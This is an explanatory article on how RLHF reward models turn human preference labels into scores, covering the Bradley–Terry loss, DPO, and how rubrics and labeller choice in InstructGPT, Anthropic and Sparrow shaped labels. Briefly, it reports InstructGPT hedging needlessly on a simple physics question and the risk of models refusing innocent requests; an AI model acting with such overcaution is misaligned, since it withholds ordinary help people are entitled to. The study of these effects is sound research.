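# What reward models learn from human preference labels, and why those labels are not an objective standard of truth

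## How do comparisons between answers become a reward score?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Chatbot developers apply it to a language model that has already learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. That earlier training lets the model continue almost any passage, but does little to make it answer questions helpfully or decline dangerous requests. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that awards points for what the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to collect more of them. Nobody has managed to write such a rule for "a good answer". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents RLHF as a way around this difficulty, because people define the objective through their feedback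 instead of a designer specifying it in advance.

Most commonly, people compare answers, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to score any answer with a single number. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. What the scores measure depends on which instructions the people followed, which answers they saw, and who they were.

### From a prompt to a trained chatbot

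The process starts with a prompt, the text a user types, such as "Do antibiotics help with a cold?" A language model then writes two or more candidate answers. One might be short: "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics only act on bacteria." Another might be longer and kinder, with sensible advice about rest and fluids, but wrongly claim that antibiotics shorten a cold by a day or two.

A labeller then reads the candidates and picks the better one. Labellers (many papers say "annotators") are people a developer pays or asks to judge model answers. They follow a rubric, which is the set of criteria they must apply, together with any examples, priorities and answers to their questions that the developer supplies. In some projects, a language model, called an AI judge, applies the rubric instead.

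The result is a preference label, a record that a labeller preferred one answer to another for the same prompt. In its early work, the AI company Anthropic let labellers mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but training still reduced each judgement to a win or loss, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Labellers can also rank several answers at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

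*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, shows the remaining steps in a simple setting. The team gathered candidate summaries from several sources, including their current model, an earlier version of it, and the posts' own writers. Hired labellers compared two summaries at a time and picked the one they judged to convey the post more faithfully to someone who could not read it. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons. They built the reward model by giving a language model a new final layer that outputs one number for a post and a summary. They then trained it to predict the log odds that a summary is the better one, "as judged by our labelers".

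The last step trains the model that writes the answers, called the policy in reinforcement learning. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human needs to read these answers. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the updated policy's answers and repeat the cycle.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

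The step from choices to numbers usually rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Applied to answers, it reads:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two candidate answers, and r(x, y) is the score of y as an answer to x. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller who sees both answers chooses y. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Using the Bradley–Terry model means assuming that the chance of a labeller choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

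Developers do not know the scores in advance. They have a dataset D of preference labels, each consisting of a prompt x, a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l, and they look for the scoring function that makes the recorded choices most probable. That amounts to minimising the following loss:

L(r) = − average over D of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss for a single label is small when the winner's score is well above the loser's and large when the order is wrong. Some worked values, using natural logarithms:

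| Score gap | Predicted chance that the higher-scored answer wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Scores can also be calculated from choices. Suppose 100 labellers compare the same two answers and 80 of them choose y. If Δ is y's score minus the other answer's, the average loss on these labels is −0.8 log σ(Δ) − 0.2 log σ(−Δ). This is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing y, σ(Δ), matches the labellers' 80% share, which gives Δ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If all 100 labellers agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. The analysis in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty on large scores.

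Real datasets almost never contain 100 votes on one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers come with only N/2 labels. A reward model must therefore estimate most win rates from labellers' choices between other answers, often to other prompts.

Sun and colleagues also give one set of assumptions that would justify the formula. They assume that every answer has a fixed underlying value, that each labeller perceives this value with a personal bias, and that the difference between a labeller's biases towards two answers follows a standard logistic distribution. A reward model that predicts choices well gives some support to the idea that one number per answer is enough to predict them, but that is a weaker claim than saying each answer has a true value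 that labellers perceive imperfectly. In *Lecture 2* of his online course on RLHF, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". For instance, in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that votes between closely related chatbots on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena are more lopsided than single scores predict, though they do not claim to have shown the same for reward models.

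In this formula, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that labellers prefer the higher-scoring answer, so it measures how predictable their choice is. If two answers were identical except for one glaring spelling mistake, nearly every labeller would choose the clean version, and the fitted gap would be large even though the answers barely differ in substance. Labellers might split evenly between two answers that give opposite advice on a hard medical question, and those answers would then receive almost the same score.

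### A score without a zero

The loss depends only on the differences between scores. If two answers to a prompt score 5 and 4, the predicted win rate for the first is 73%, and it is still 73% if they score −95 and −96. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every predicted win rate unchanged.

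The score therefore has no absolute zero, and developers choose one by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A positive score meant that a summary was better than the average reference summary, as their labellers would judge it. A different convention would have changed which summaries scored above 0. Comparisons of scores between prompts are also poorly supported. A trained reward model can output 2 for an answer about colds and 1 for an answer about tax law, but if labellers only ever compared answers to the same prompt, their labels don't show whether the first answer is better.

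No threshold in the score therefore separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, or true answers from false ones. If both candidates contain errors, one is still labeled the winner. Lambert likewise notes that the winning response in preference data is "often not a globally correct answer", only the better of those shown.

### What training does with the score

Since the missing zero is the same for every answer to a prompt, it does no harm when the policy is choosing among those answers. The usual training objective is:

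maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β controls how strongly that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards answers unlike any that labellers had compared, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

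In Rafailov and colleagues' exact solution, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the reference model writes two answers equally often and 80% of labellers prefer y to y′, the reward gap is ln 4. With β = 1, the best policy writes y four times as often as y′, matching the labellers' 80/20 split. With β = 0.1, it writes y about a million times as often, so the answer that one labeller in five preferred almost disappears from the output. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

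The same solution leads to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula so that the score becomes β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's for the same prompt, so a developer can apply the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the policy. DPO uses the same labels, so anything that influenced them also affects the resulting policy.

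### The rubric that the formula omits

The labeller in the antibiotics example had instructions. If the rubric puts accuracy first, a labeller who knows some medicine will choose the short answer. Under a rubric that rewards warmth and practical detail, the same labeller may well choose the longer one. To show this dependence, write the rubric as c:

P(y beats y′ | x, c) = σ(r(x, y, c) − r(x, y′, c))

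Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, use a closely related form, in which the probability depends on the user's intent or on a stated context. They also built a dataset of more than 20,000 synthetic examples in which the preferred answer reverses when the criterion changes. In one example, the prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favours verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other favours attention to the economic impact on the food industry. Any score of the form r(x, y) must either give the two essays equal values or rank one above the other, and a ranking that matches the label under one criterion contradicts the label under the other.

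The usual loss takes the prompt x, the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l as inputs, but not the labelling criterion c. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context", and their examples include the labelling criterion and the labeller's identity. When all the labels come from one rubric, leaving out c does not make the fit worse, because r(x, y) is then r(x, y, c) with c held constant, but readers still need to know c to interpret the score.

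The loss also contains no measure of truth or goodness. If a rubric told labellers to choose whichever answer contained more false statements, the same loss would train a reward model to score false answers above true ones. If the labellers were consistent, the model could fit their choices as well as it would under a sensible rubric. Machine learning researchers call labels "ground truth" when they treat them as correct by definition and train or grade a model against them. Preference labels play that role here, so a reward model with 75% accuracy has matched 75% of the recorded choices, whether or not those choices were good. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to work in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective", meaning that the feedback determines what the system should pursue, not what is true about the world.

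The score can still reflect truth through the labels. A labeller who knows the facts, follows a rubric that requires accuracy, and has time to check will tend to choose true answers, and the reward model will learn whatever features of the text go with those choices. In mathematics, developers can build the pairs automatically, with a correct solution as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser, as Lambert describes in *Lecture 8*. Those labels track correctness because a check of the solutions determined the winner. In measurement theory, correctness would be the construct, the quality that a measurement is supposed to capture. The Bradley–Terry loss handles only the measurement, so any argument that the measurement captures the construct has to rest on how the labels were produced.

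### Rubric, candidates and people

Three features of that process can each change the score while the other two stay fixed.

The rubric determines what makes one answer better than the other. Changing the order of its priorities can lead the same labeller to reverse the label on the same two answers about antibiotics.

Labellers can compare only the answers they are shown, so a dataset in which every answer about colds is curt holds no direct evidence of how they would receive a kind one. The sampling distribution (how often each kind of answer and each pairing appears) also matters, because the loss is an average over the dataset and common pairings weigh more. These weights can affect the fitted score gaps when the model is approximate and each answer has only one comparison. They would not if the Bradley–Terry assumption held exactly, labels were unlimited, and chains of comparisons linked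 all the answers to a prompt.

The choices depend on who applies the rubric, because instructions leave room for interpretation and labellers differ in knowledge, taste and care. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work throughout. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons. The researchers, who had devised the criteria, agreed with one another on 73%.

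## What are labellers told to judge, and whose standard is it?

Many developers say they train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, but they have told labellers different things about what those words mean. OpenAI wrote long definitions and hired people who tended to agree with its researchers. Anthropic largely let its labellers decide what the words meant, while DeepMind broke them down into short rules. The training loss doesn't include the instructions or how the developer chose its labellers, so anyone who wants to know whose standard a reward model has learned has to look at both.

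### Summaries that the researchers would call good

In OpenAI's early RLHF work on language models, labellers judged on the researchers' behalf. Ziegler and colleagues, who trained models to continue and summarise text in 2019, gave labellers written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosopher's study of the roles that labellers play, describes this work and quotes Stiennon and colleagues, who likewise wanted their Reddit summaries to be "as good as possible, according to our judgments".

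They also told labellers what "good" meant. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) quotes the guidelines, under which a summary should be shorter than the post but keep its "essence". It should also try to achieve the same purpose as the post and convey the same information. If someone describes a quarrel with a flatmate and asks whether to move out, a summary that reports the quarrel accurately but drops the question keeps most of the information but loses the post's purpose. Labellers also had to consider how good a summary was for its length, since a longer one can usually fit more in.

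Labellers often disagreed, even with a written definition and close supervision. Stiennon and colleagues found that two labellers agreed about 71% of the time when choosing between summaries from a model trained on human-written examples.

### Helpful, truthful and harmless

OpenAI moved from summaries to almost anything its customers typed with InstructGPT, including requests for stories, brainstorming and rewriting. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. The definitions below come from the instructions they published for the final evaluations.

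A helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It answers the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, without rambling or assuming that "football" means the American game. A truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise rather than say the matter is unclear. A harmless answer doesn't harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. Bad real-world advice also counts as harmful.

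Labellers still had to guess at some things, because most prompts came from customers they couldn't question. Early in the project, the researchers asked them whether each output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the output. Labellers instead answered narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

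About 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, did this work. Candidates first flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own results on each task. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored these replies out of seven, with a soft cutoff of six. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers wanted a group that could together cover many backgrounds, but they could not legally hire by demographic criteria. They treated the cutoffs as guides and used their judgement to make the final choice.

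Once hired, labellers went through training, received detailed instructions for each task, and could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room. The instructions changed during the project, partly because the researchers came to understand better what they wanted to measure. The rubric c from the previous section was therefore not quite constant, and early and late labels could follow somewhat different rules.

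Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly. The labellers made their choices as paid workers following OpenAI's instructions. Customers influenced the data through their prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI picked those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Of the 19 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

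The team checked whether the model had merely learned the tastes of these particular labellers. A second group, who had passed no screening test and produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. They also agreed with one another slightly more often than the training labellers did, 77% against 73%. The researchers then split the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The reward models had evidently learned preferences that the labellers shared. However, the second group came from the same two suppliers and also did paid work for OpenAI, so these results can't show how people with a different idea of a good answer would have chosen.

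### One order of priorities for training, another for evaluation

Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and Ouyang and colleagues ranked them differently at different stages. They told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". They did not use the second ranking in training because the model would have had to learn to refuse some requests. The right amount of refusal varies between applications, and the model might also have learned to refuse innocent requests.

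The evaluation instructions also contain an exception. A labeller should still choose an answer that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is in a high-stakes area such as medical advice, legal advice or therapy.

The evaluation rules favour the short, accurate answer about antibiotics and colds, because the question is medical and the exception doesn't apply. Under the training order, a labeller could reasonably choose the longer, kinder answer while knowing that its claim about antibiotics is false.

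InstructGPT's reward model therefore learned from labellers who put helpfulness first, while the main results came from labellers with a different order of priorities. These labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. So training under one order improved answers as judged under the other, at least on average. This isn't very surprising, since an answer that ignores the request or invents facts will tend to do badly under both.

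The average is much less informative about cases where the criteria conflict. The labellers tagged only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, so requests where helping could cause harm were probably a small part of the total. For those requests, Ouyang and colleagues report that their models usually did what the user asked. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. We would expect labels that put helpfulness first to produce this behaviour, but the team didn't train a second model on labels that put avoiding harm first, so we don't know how much of it came from the labelling instructions.

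The researchers suspect that another of their instructions made the finished model sometimes hedge on simple questions. They had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. The researchers think labellers favoured cautious answers and the reward model generalised the pattern, though they didn't test this.

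### Open words and specific rules

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic chose not to define helpfulness and harmlessness. They wanted to test training techniques, and mostly let workers interpret the words "as they see fit". Workers wrote their own prompts in open-ended conversations and chose between two responses at each turn. In one task they chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so training a harmless assistant requires treating the response they chose as the worse one.

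Bai and colleagues also hired differently. They began with US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They didn't select workers for agreement with the researchers, and when they checked later, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with OpenAI's projects. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter quality control, but only about 30 people regularly received the high-priority tasks.

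The paper's appendix shows that workers had more guidance than "as they see fit" suggests. Expanded instructions told them to check specific claims, be suspicious of web links and never reward a false statement. The instructions also said the assistant should be polite and refuse highly inappropriate requests. In one example, they call a reply that gives an exact fare of $317 for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta "a terrible response", because the model had no access to the fare. Researchers were also in daily contact with the regular workers on Slack, where they discussed difficult cases.

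Workers may not have followed the written guidance closely. Bai and colleagues say that they didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and that workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. A criterion can have only a modest influence on the labels even when the instructions put it in bold type and give examples.

DeepMind's researchers tried to leave less room for interpretation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divides the goals of helpful, correct and harmless dialogue into 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow. One rule forbids threatening statements, another forbids claims to have feelings or religious beliefs, and a third forbids financial advice but allows general answers about investment. The researchers consulted published classifications of harmful language before writing the rules,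 and asked an in-house legal expert about the rules on legal, financial and medical advice. They kept each rule short enough to understand on its own.

Labellers worked through a tutorial and comprehension checks, then did two kinds of task. In one, they picked the best of several replies in a conversation, much as in the other projects. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and judged whether it had. The two kinds of data trained different reward models, so the detailed rules covered only part of what Sparrow learned. The rules also let labellers find fault with both answers, which a plain comparison doesn't. For example, Sparrow had rules about medical advice, so a labeller might well decide that both antibiotics answers broke one.

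Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules made labels more consistent. They collected 1,078 conversations. In about half, people tried to make the chatbot break one particular rule. In the rest, people had only a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific harm rules listed as examples. New labellers then judged every conversation against all the rules, two people to each rule. To compare the specific rules with the general one, the team combined the specific judgements into a single judgement of whether the chatbot broke any specific harm rule. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.53 for the combined judgement and 0.37 for the general rule.

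Specific rules also drew labellers' attention to problems they would otherwise have overlooked. Labellers with the general rule seldom tried to elicit financial advice, even though it was on their list of examples. But in at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule, labellers found harms that no specific rule covered, mainly dangerous information and misinformation.

Higher agreement shows that labellers understood the question in more similar ways, not that DeepMind chose the right rules. Labellers would agree almost perfectly on whether a response broke a rule against using the letter "z", but that rule would be useless as a guide to harm.

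Commercial guidelines can ask labellers what people prefer while also telling them what to prioritise. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template from a company that supplies experts to label AI training data, describes the work as a study of which responses people prefer and why. It then tells labellers to rank outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", and to explain any trade-offs in writing. A labeller who cares most about accuracy has to set that preference aside, so nobody can tell from the data how many people share it. The template is a sample for clients, and AI companies may use quite different instructions.

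### "Alignment" as an empty signifier

These projects all describe their purpose as alignment, or as making models follow human preferences or values. Kirk and colleagues argue that "alignment" works as an empty signifier, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word that people with different aims can unite behind because it has no fixed meaning. Laclau also links empty signifiers to power, because a group that gets its own meaning of the word accepted can present its particular interest as everybody's.

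Nearly everyone can agree that AI should be aligned with human values if those values are left unspecified. A developer who collects preference labels has to specify them or let someone else decide. Somebody writes the guidelines, hires the labellers and decides what counts as a mistake. Kirk and colleagues describe this as the question of "which" values becoming a question of "whose".

They suggest that developers state two choices. One is whether labellers judge general quality or named traits such as honesty. The other is whether the developer prescribes a definition or leaves labellers to supply their own, a distinction they take from earlier work by Röttger and colleagues. They classify the Reddit summaries as a broad goal with a prescribed definition, and Anthropic's data as named traits without a prescribed definition. Public voting on which of two chatbots gave the better answer has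 neither named traits nor definitions. They don't say that any of these arrangements is best, but they think disagreement means different things under each. It looks like error if the developer has prescribed a definition, but it may be what the developer wants to learn about if labellers are supposed to use their own.

The argument applies better to slogans than to the longer instructions. OpenAI's definition of truthfulness is detailed enough to settle the question about Hillary Clinton, so "truthful" is hardly empty there. Kirk and colleagues also accept that people mostly agree about extreme cases, and that labellers probably assume a chatbot shouldn't endanger life even if nobody tells them. But when a developer leaves "harmless" undefined, whichever labellers it has end up defining it. In Anthropic's case, those were a few dozen people, most of them in the United States. Kirk and colleagues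 think this seemingly open arrangement may be more dangerous than an explicit company policy, because the influence is harder to see.

### Three roles for a labeller

Coyne approaches the same problem by asking why a developer should care what a labeller chooses. When a labeller calls an answer harmful and the developer disagrees, the labeller's role determines whether the developer has any reason to defer.

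If labellers stand in for the designers, the developer has no reason to defer to them when they disagree with the designers. The labeller's task was to choose as the designers would have chosen if they'd had time to read every answer, and the designers have final authority on what that choice would be.

If labellers supply evidence, the developer should take the disagreement seriously. The evidence might concern a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.

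If labellers have authority, their choice gives the developer a reason to change the system even if it doesn't show that the developer was mistaken. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. One paid worker doesn't have this authority, but he suggests that a group could have it if its members were a random or representative selection of the population and the developer had agreed to be bound by their decisions. He thinks this is possible even though developers set up the process, because governments create independent agencies and then keep their distance from them, and companies could do the same.

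The roles lead to different choices when a developer designs a labelling project.

| Role | Whom to hire | How to word the question | How to check quality | How to combine several votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels, or check that labellers agree | A majority vote usually suffices |
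| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Check that labellers agree | A majority vote usually suffices |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't expect agreement, and don't use the designers' labels | Keep the share of votes on each side |
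| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be allowed to produce this? | Don't expect agreement, and don't use the designers' labels | A fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

The designers' own labels in the fourth column are often called gold labels. Researchers label a small set of examples themselves, mix these into the labellers' work, and reward labellers whose labels match their own. This makes sense if the target is the researchers' opinion, but it would distort a survey of public opinion.

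Majority voting on facts rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If labellers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of eleven about 92%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time. Adding labellers therefore improves accuracy on questions they usually get right and reduces it where they share a misconception.

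When labels are meant to measure a community's views, majority voting discards information about how divided the community is. In the earlier example, where 80 of 100 labellers preferred one answer, the 80/20 split is what a survey would aim to measure, and the Bradley–Terry score gap of ln 4 preserves it. If a developer first reduces the 100 votes to a single majority label, the reward model is trained without any record that a fifth of the labellers disagreed. In practice, developers often don't have multiple votes to combine. To save money, the InstructGPT team had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so its dataset contains very little direct information about how divided people were on any given pair.

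### How well do the roles fit real projects?

Coyne classifies the summarisation work and InstructGPT as examples of extension, and Anthropic's data and Sparrow as examples of evidence. He takes his examples of authority from other work, such as *Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022), which lets a developer choose which groups of labellers decide a classification and in what proportions.

The summarisation work is the clearest case, because the researchers said outright that their own judgements set the standard. This is mostly true of InstructGPT too, since its researchers wrote the instructions, settled hard cases and hired people who agreed with them. Coyne supports this by quoting Ouyang and colleagues, who say they are aligning to their own preferences, but that is one of several points in their discussion. Just before it, they say that they are aligning to the labellers, who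 disagree with one another on many examples. Labellers also had to work out what each customer wanted, and the researchers had no special knowledge of that.

Anthropic's labels are harder to treat as evidence. Bai and colleagues did select workers for their presumed good judgement and didn't require them to agree with the researchers, but it is unclear what their labels were meant to be evidence of. Around 30 regular workers, chosen for the quality of their writing, are a poor sample of public opinion. If the workers were meant to identify some fact about harmfulness, their 63% agreement with the researchers is hard to interpret, because either side could have been wrong. The simplest interpretation is that the team needed workable labels to test its training methods and had no settled view of the labellers' role.

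Coyne's classification of Sparrow seems doubtful. Coyne argues that asking whether a chatbot broke a rule suggests there is an objective fact for labellers to detect. That may be true of checking a conversation against the rules, but DeepMind decided what the rules were. A ban on financial advice reflects a company's view of its legal and social responsibilities, and Coyne's own example of wording that suits extension is "Which best fits company policy?" Kirk and colleagues also group Sparrow with the projects that prescribe a definition. It makes more sense to say that DeepMind's researchers set the standard and labellers supplied evidence about whether a conversation met it. Coyne gives almost the same two-part description of systems in which an AI judge applies written principles.

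The roles are probably more useful for separate questions than for whole projects. Similarly, Coyne's main recommendation is that developers divide labelling into separate qualities and use a suitable process for each. Checking whether a stated dose of medicine is correct requires evidence from people who know the subject. The developer may reasonably decide whether a chatbot sounds cheerful or formal. Coyne thinks a representative group should decide how the chatbot handles a political controversy. He regards the choice between roles as largely metaethical, because it depends on what kind of standard, if any, the question has.

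### When a project mixes the roles

Evidence and authority can support each other. People obey a jury partly because it tends to find the truth and partly because of how the court selected it. Designers can also choose to follow someone else's opinion, such as a community's sense of what is offensive. Labellers who know that community then carry out the designers' wishes by reporting its views.

Coyne describes three problems that arise when the combination isn't coherent. The first, which he calls self-defeat, occurs when one part of a project undermines another. For instance, a developer might recruit labellers to represent community standards and then dismiss those who disagree with the company. He finds a mild case at Anthropic, where workers were supposed to use their own judgement but discussed hard cases with the researchers on Slack.

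He finds another in InstructGPT's screening tests on sensitive speech, which seem to him to test for independent insight in labellers who were meant to copy the researchers. But the flagging test fits extension, because Ouyang and colleagues labelled the examples themselves and measured how well candidates matched them. Only the question about topics and cultural groups tested for knowledge that the researchers might lack. That also fits extension if the researchers wanted to respect the sensitivities of groups they didn't belong to, as their stated hiring aims suggest.

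A second problem, fragmentation, comes from vague instructions. If labellers are told to pick the less harmful answer, one may think of company policy, another of their own values and a third of what their neighbours would say. The reward model then learns from a mixture of standards that matches nobody's own. Coyne thinks most instructions in the RLHF literature have this weakness, and cites the InstructGPT sentence asking labellers to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The example is a little unfair, because several paragraphs of definitions follow that sentence in the original. Still, after a page of company rules, the instructions end by asking labellers which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is a question about personal preference.

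Coyne calls the third problem misattribution. A company may tell the public that experts or representative citizens shaped its chatbot while its own staff kept control of the important decisions. If the chatbot then causes harm, those outsiders appear responsible even though they had little power over it. OpenAI largely avoids this in its account of InstructGPT, because the researchers name themselves among the people whose preferences count. Anthropic's phrase "as they see fit" comes closer to misattribution, although the company published the fuller instructions in the same paper, so readers can compare the two.

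Labelling data could confirm fragmentation more directly than it could the other problems. Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why labellers so often disagree, and labellers agreed more under Sparrow's specific rules, which is consistent with that. But the Sparrow experiment changed how detailed the question was, and didn't ask labellers whose standard they had in mind. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the exact effect of different instructions on the labels, and on the models trained from them, still needed study.

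## How much do labels change when the instructions change?

Researchers have seldom given labellers different instructions for the same chatbot answers and then compared the reward models trained on the resulting labels. The cleanest evidence comes from studies in which people labelled photographs or social media posts and only the question changed. In some chatbot datasets, people judged the same pair of answers on several criteria, which provides further evidence. Tests of one reward model on another's data are harder to interpret because more than the instructions differed.

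### Is the feature present, or is the rule broken?

Suppose a school bans clothes that show a lot of skin. It could ask people whether each outfit breaks the ban, or ask whether it shows a lot of skin and then apply the ban itself. Logically, the two methods should catch the same outfits. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do.

The researchers invented four codes, covering clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which counted as a violation. The pet code excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. The researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each code, and 20 people labelled each item under each set of instructions. Some labellers never saw the code and only reported which features were present. The researchers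 recorded a violation if a labeller ticked at least one feature. Others read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. The 3,373 participants came from Mechanical Turk, and nobody worked under two sets of instructions for the same code.

When people were asked about violations instead of features, a smaller share of them gave answers that amounted to a violation. The average share was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and pets, and less than 8 points lower for clothing and comments. The two sets of labels differed significantly for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments.

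Arithmetic could explain some of this gap, but it can't explain all of it. If a labeller has a 20% chance of ticking each of three borderline features, and the ticks are independent, they will tick at least one about 49% of the time. Someone who judges the whole dog at once may not add up small doubts like this. However, people also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often when they were judging violations, which this arithmetic doesn't explain.

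Knowing the setting might also affect the labels, since a skirt may look shorter to someone picturing an office. To test this, the researchers asked another group the feature questions and told them the setting but not the rule. Their labels still differed from the violation labels, and for meals and pets they didn't differ significantly from the original feature labels. Whether people gave their verdict before or after their reasons made no significant difference, and neither did asking about complying with the code instead of violating it.

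Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm someone. If they wrongly say that a dog breaks the rules, its owner could lose their home, which isn't a risk when they are only describing the dog's size. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

The difference between the labels carried over to the models trained on them. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using the violation labels as the correct answers. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. They lost about as much accuracy as they would from adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching a small text model from feature labels to violation labels improved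 its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model trained on feature labels improved it by 2.1%. The comment models varied a lot between training runs, so that comparison is less certain than the general pattern.

There is reason to expect smaller effects elsewhere, because the researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, which made borderline cases common. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, 63% received significantly different labels. The researchers also released the tasks in successive batches instead of randomly assigning each worker, although the effect remained when they controlled for age and gender.

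Chatbot developers have used both kinds of question. InstructGPT's labellers reported whether a text contained violent content, which is a feature, while Sparrow's labellers said whether the chatbot had broken a rule. If the same effect holds for chatbot text, a developer who converts feature reports into violations will train a stricter model than one who asks about violations. The effect on preference labels is less clear, because a labeller who has to choose between two answers can't give both the benefit of the doubt.

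### Personal opinion or a written standard

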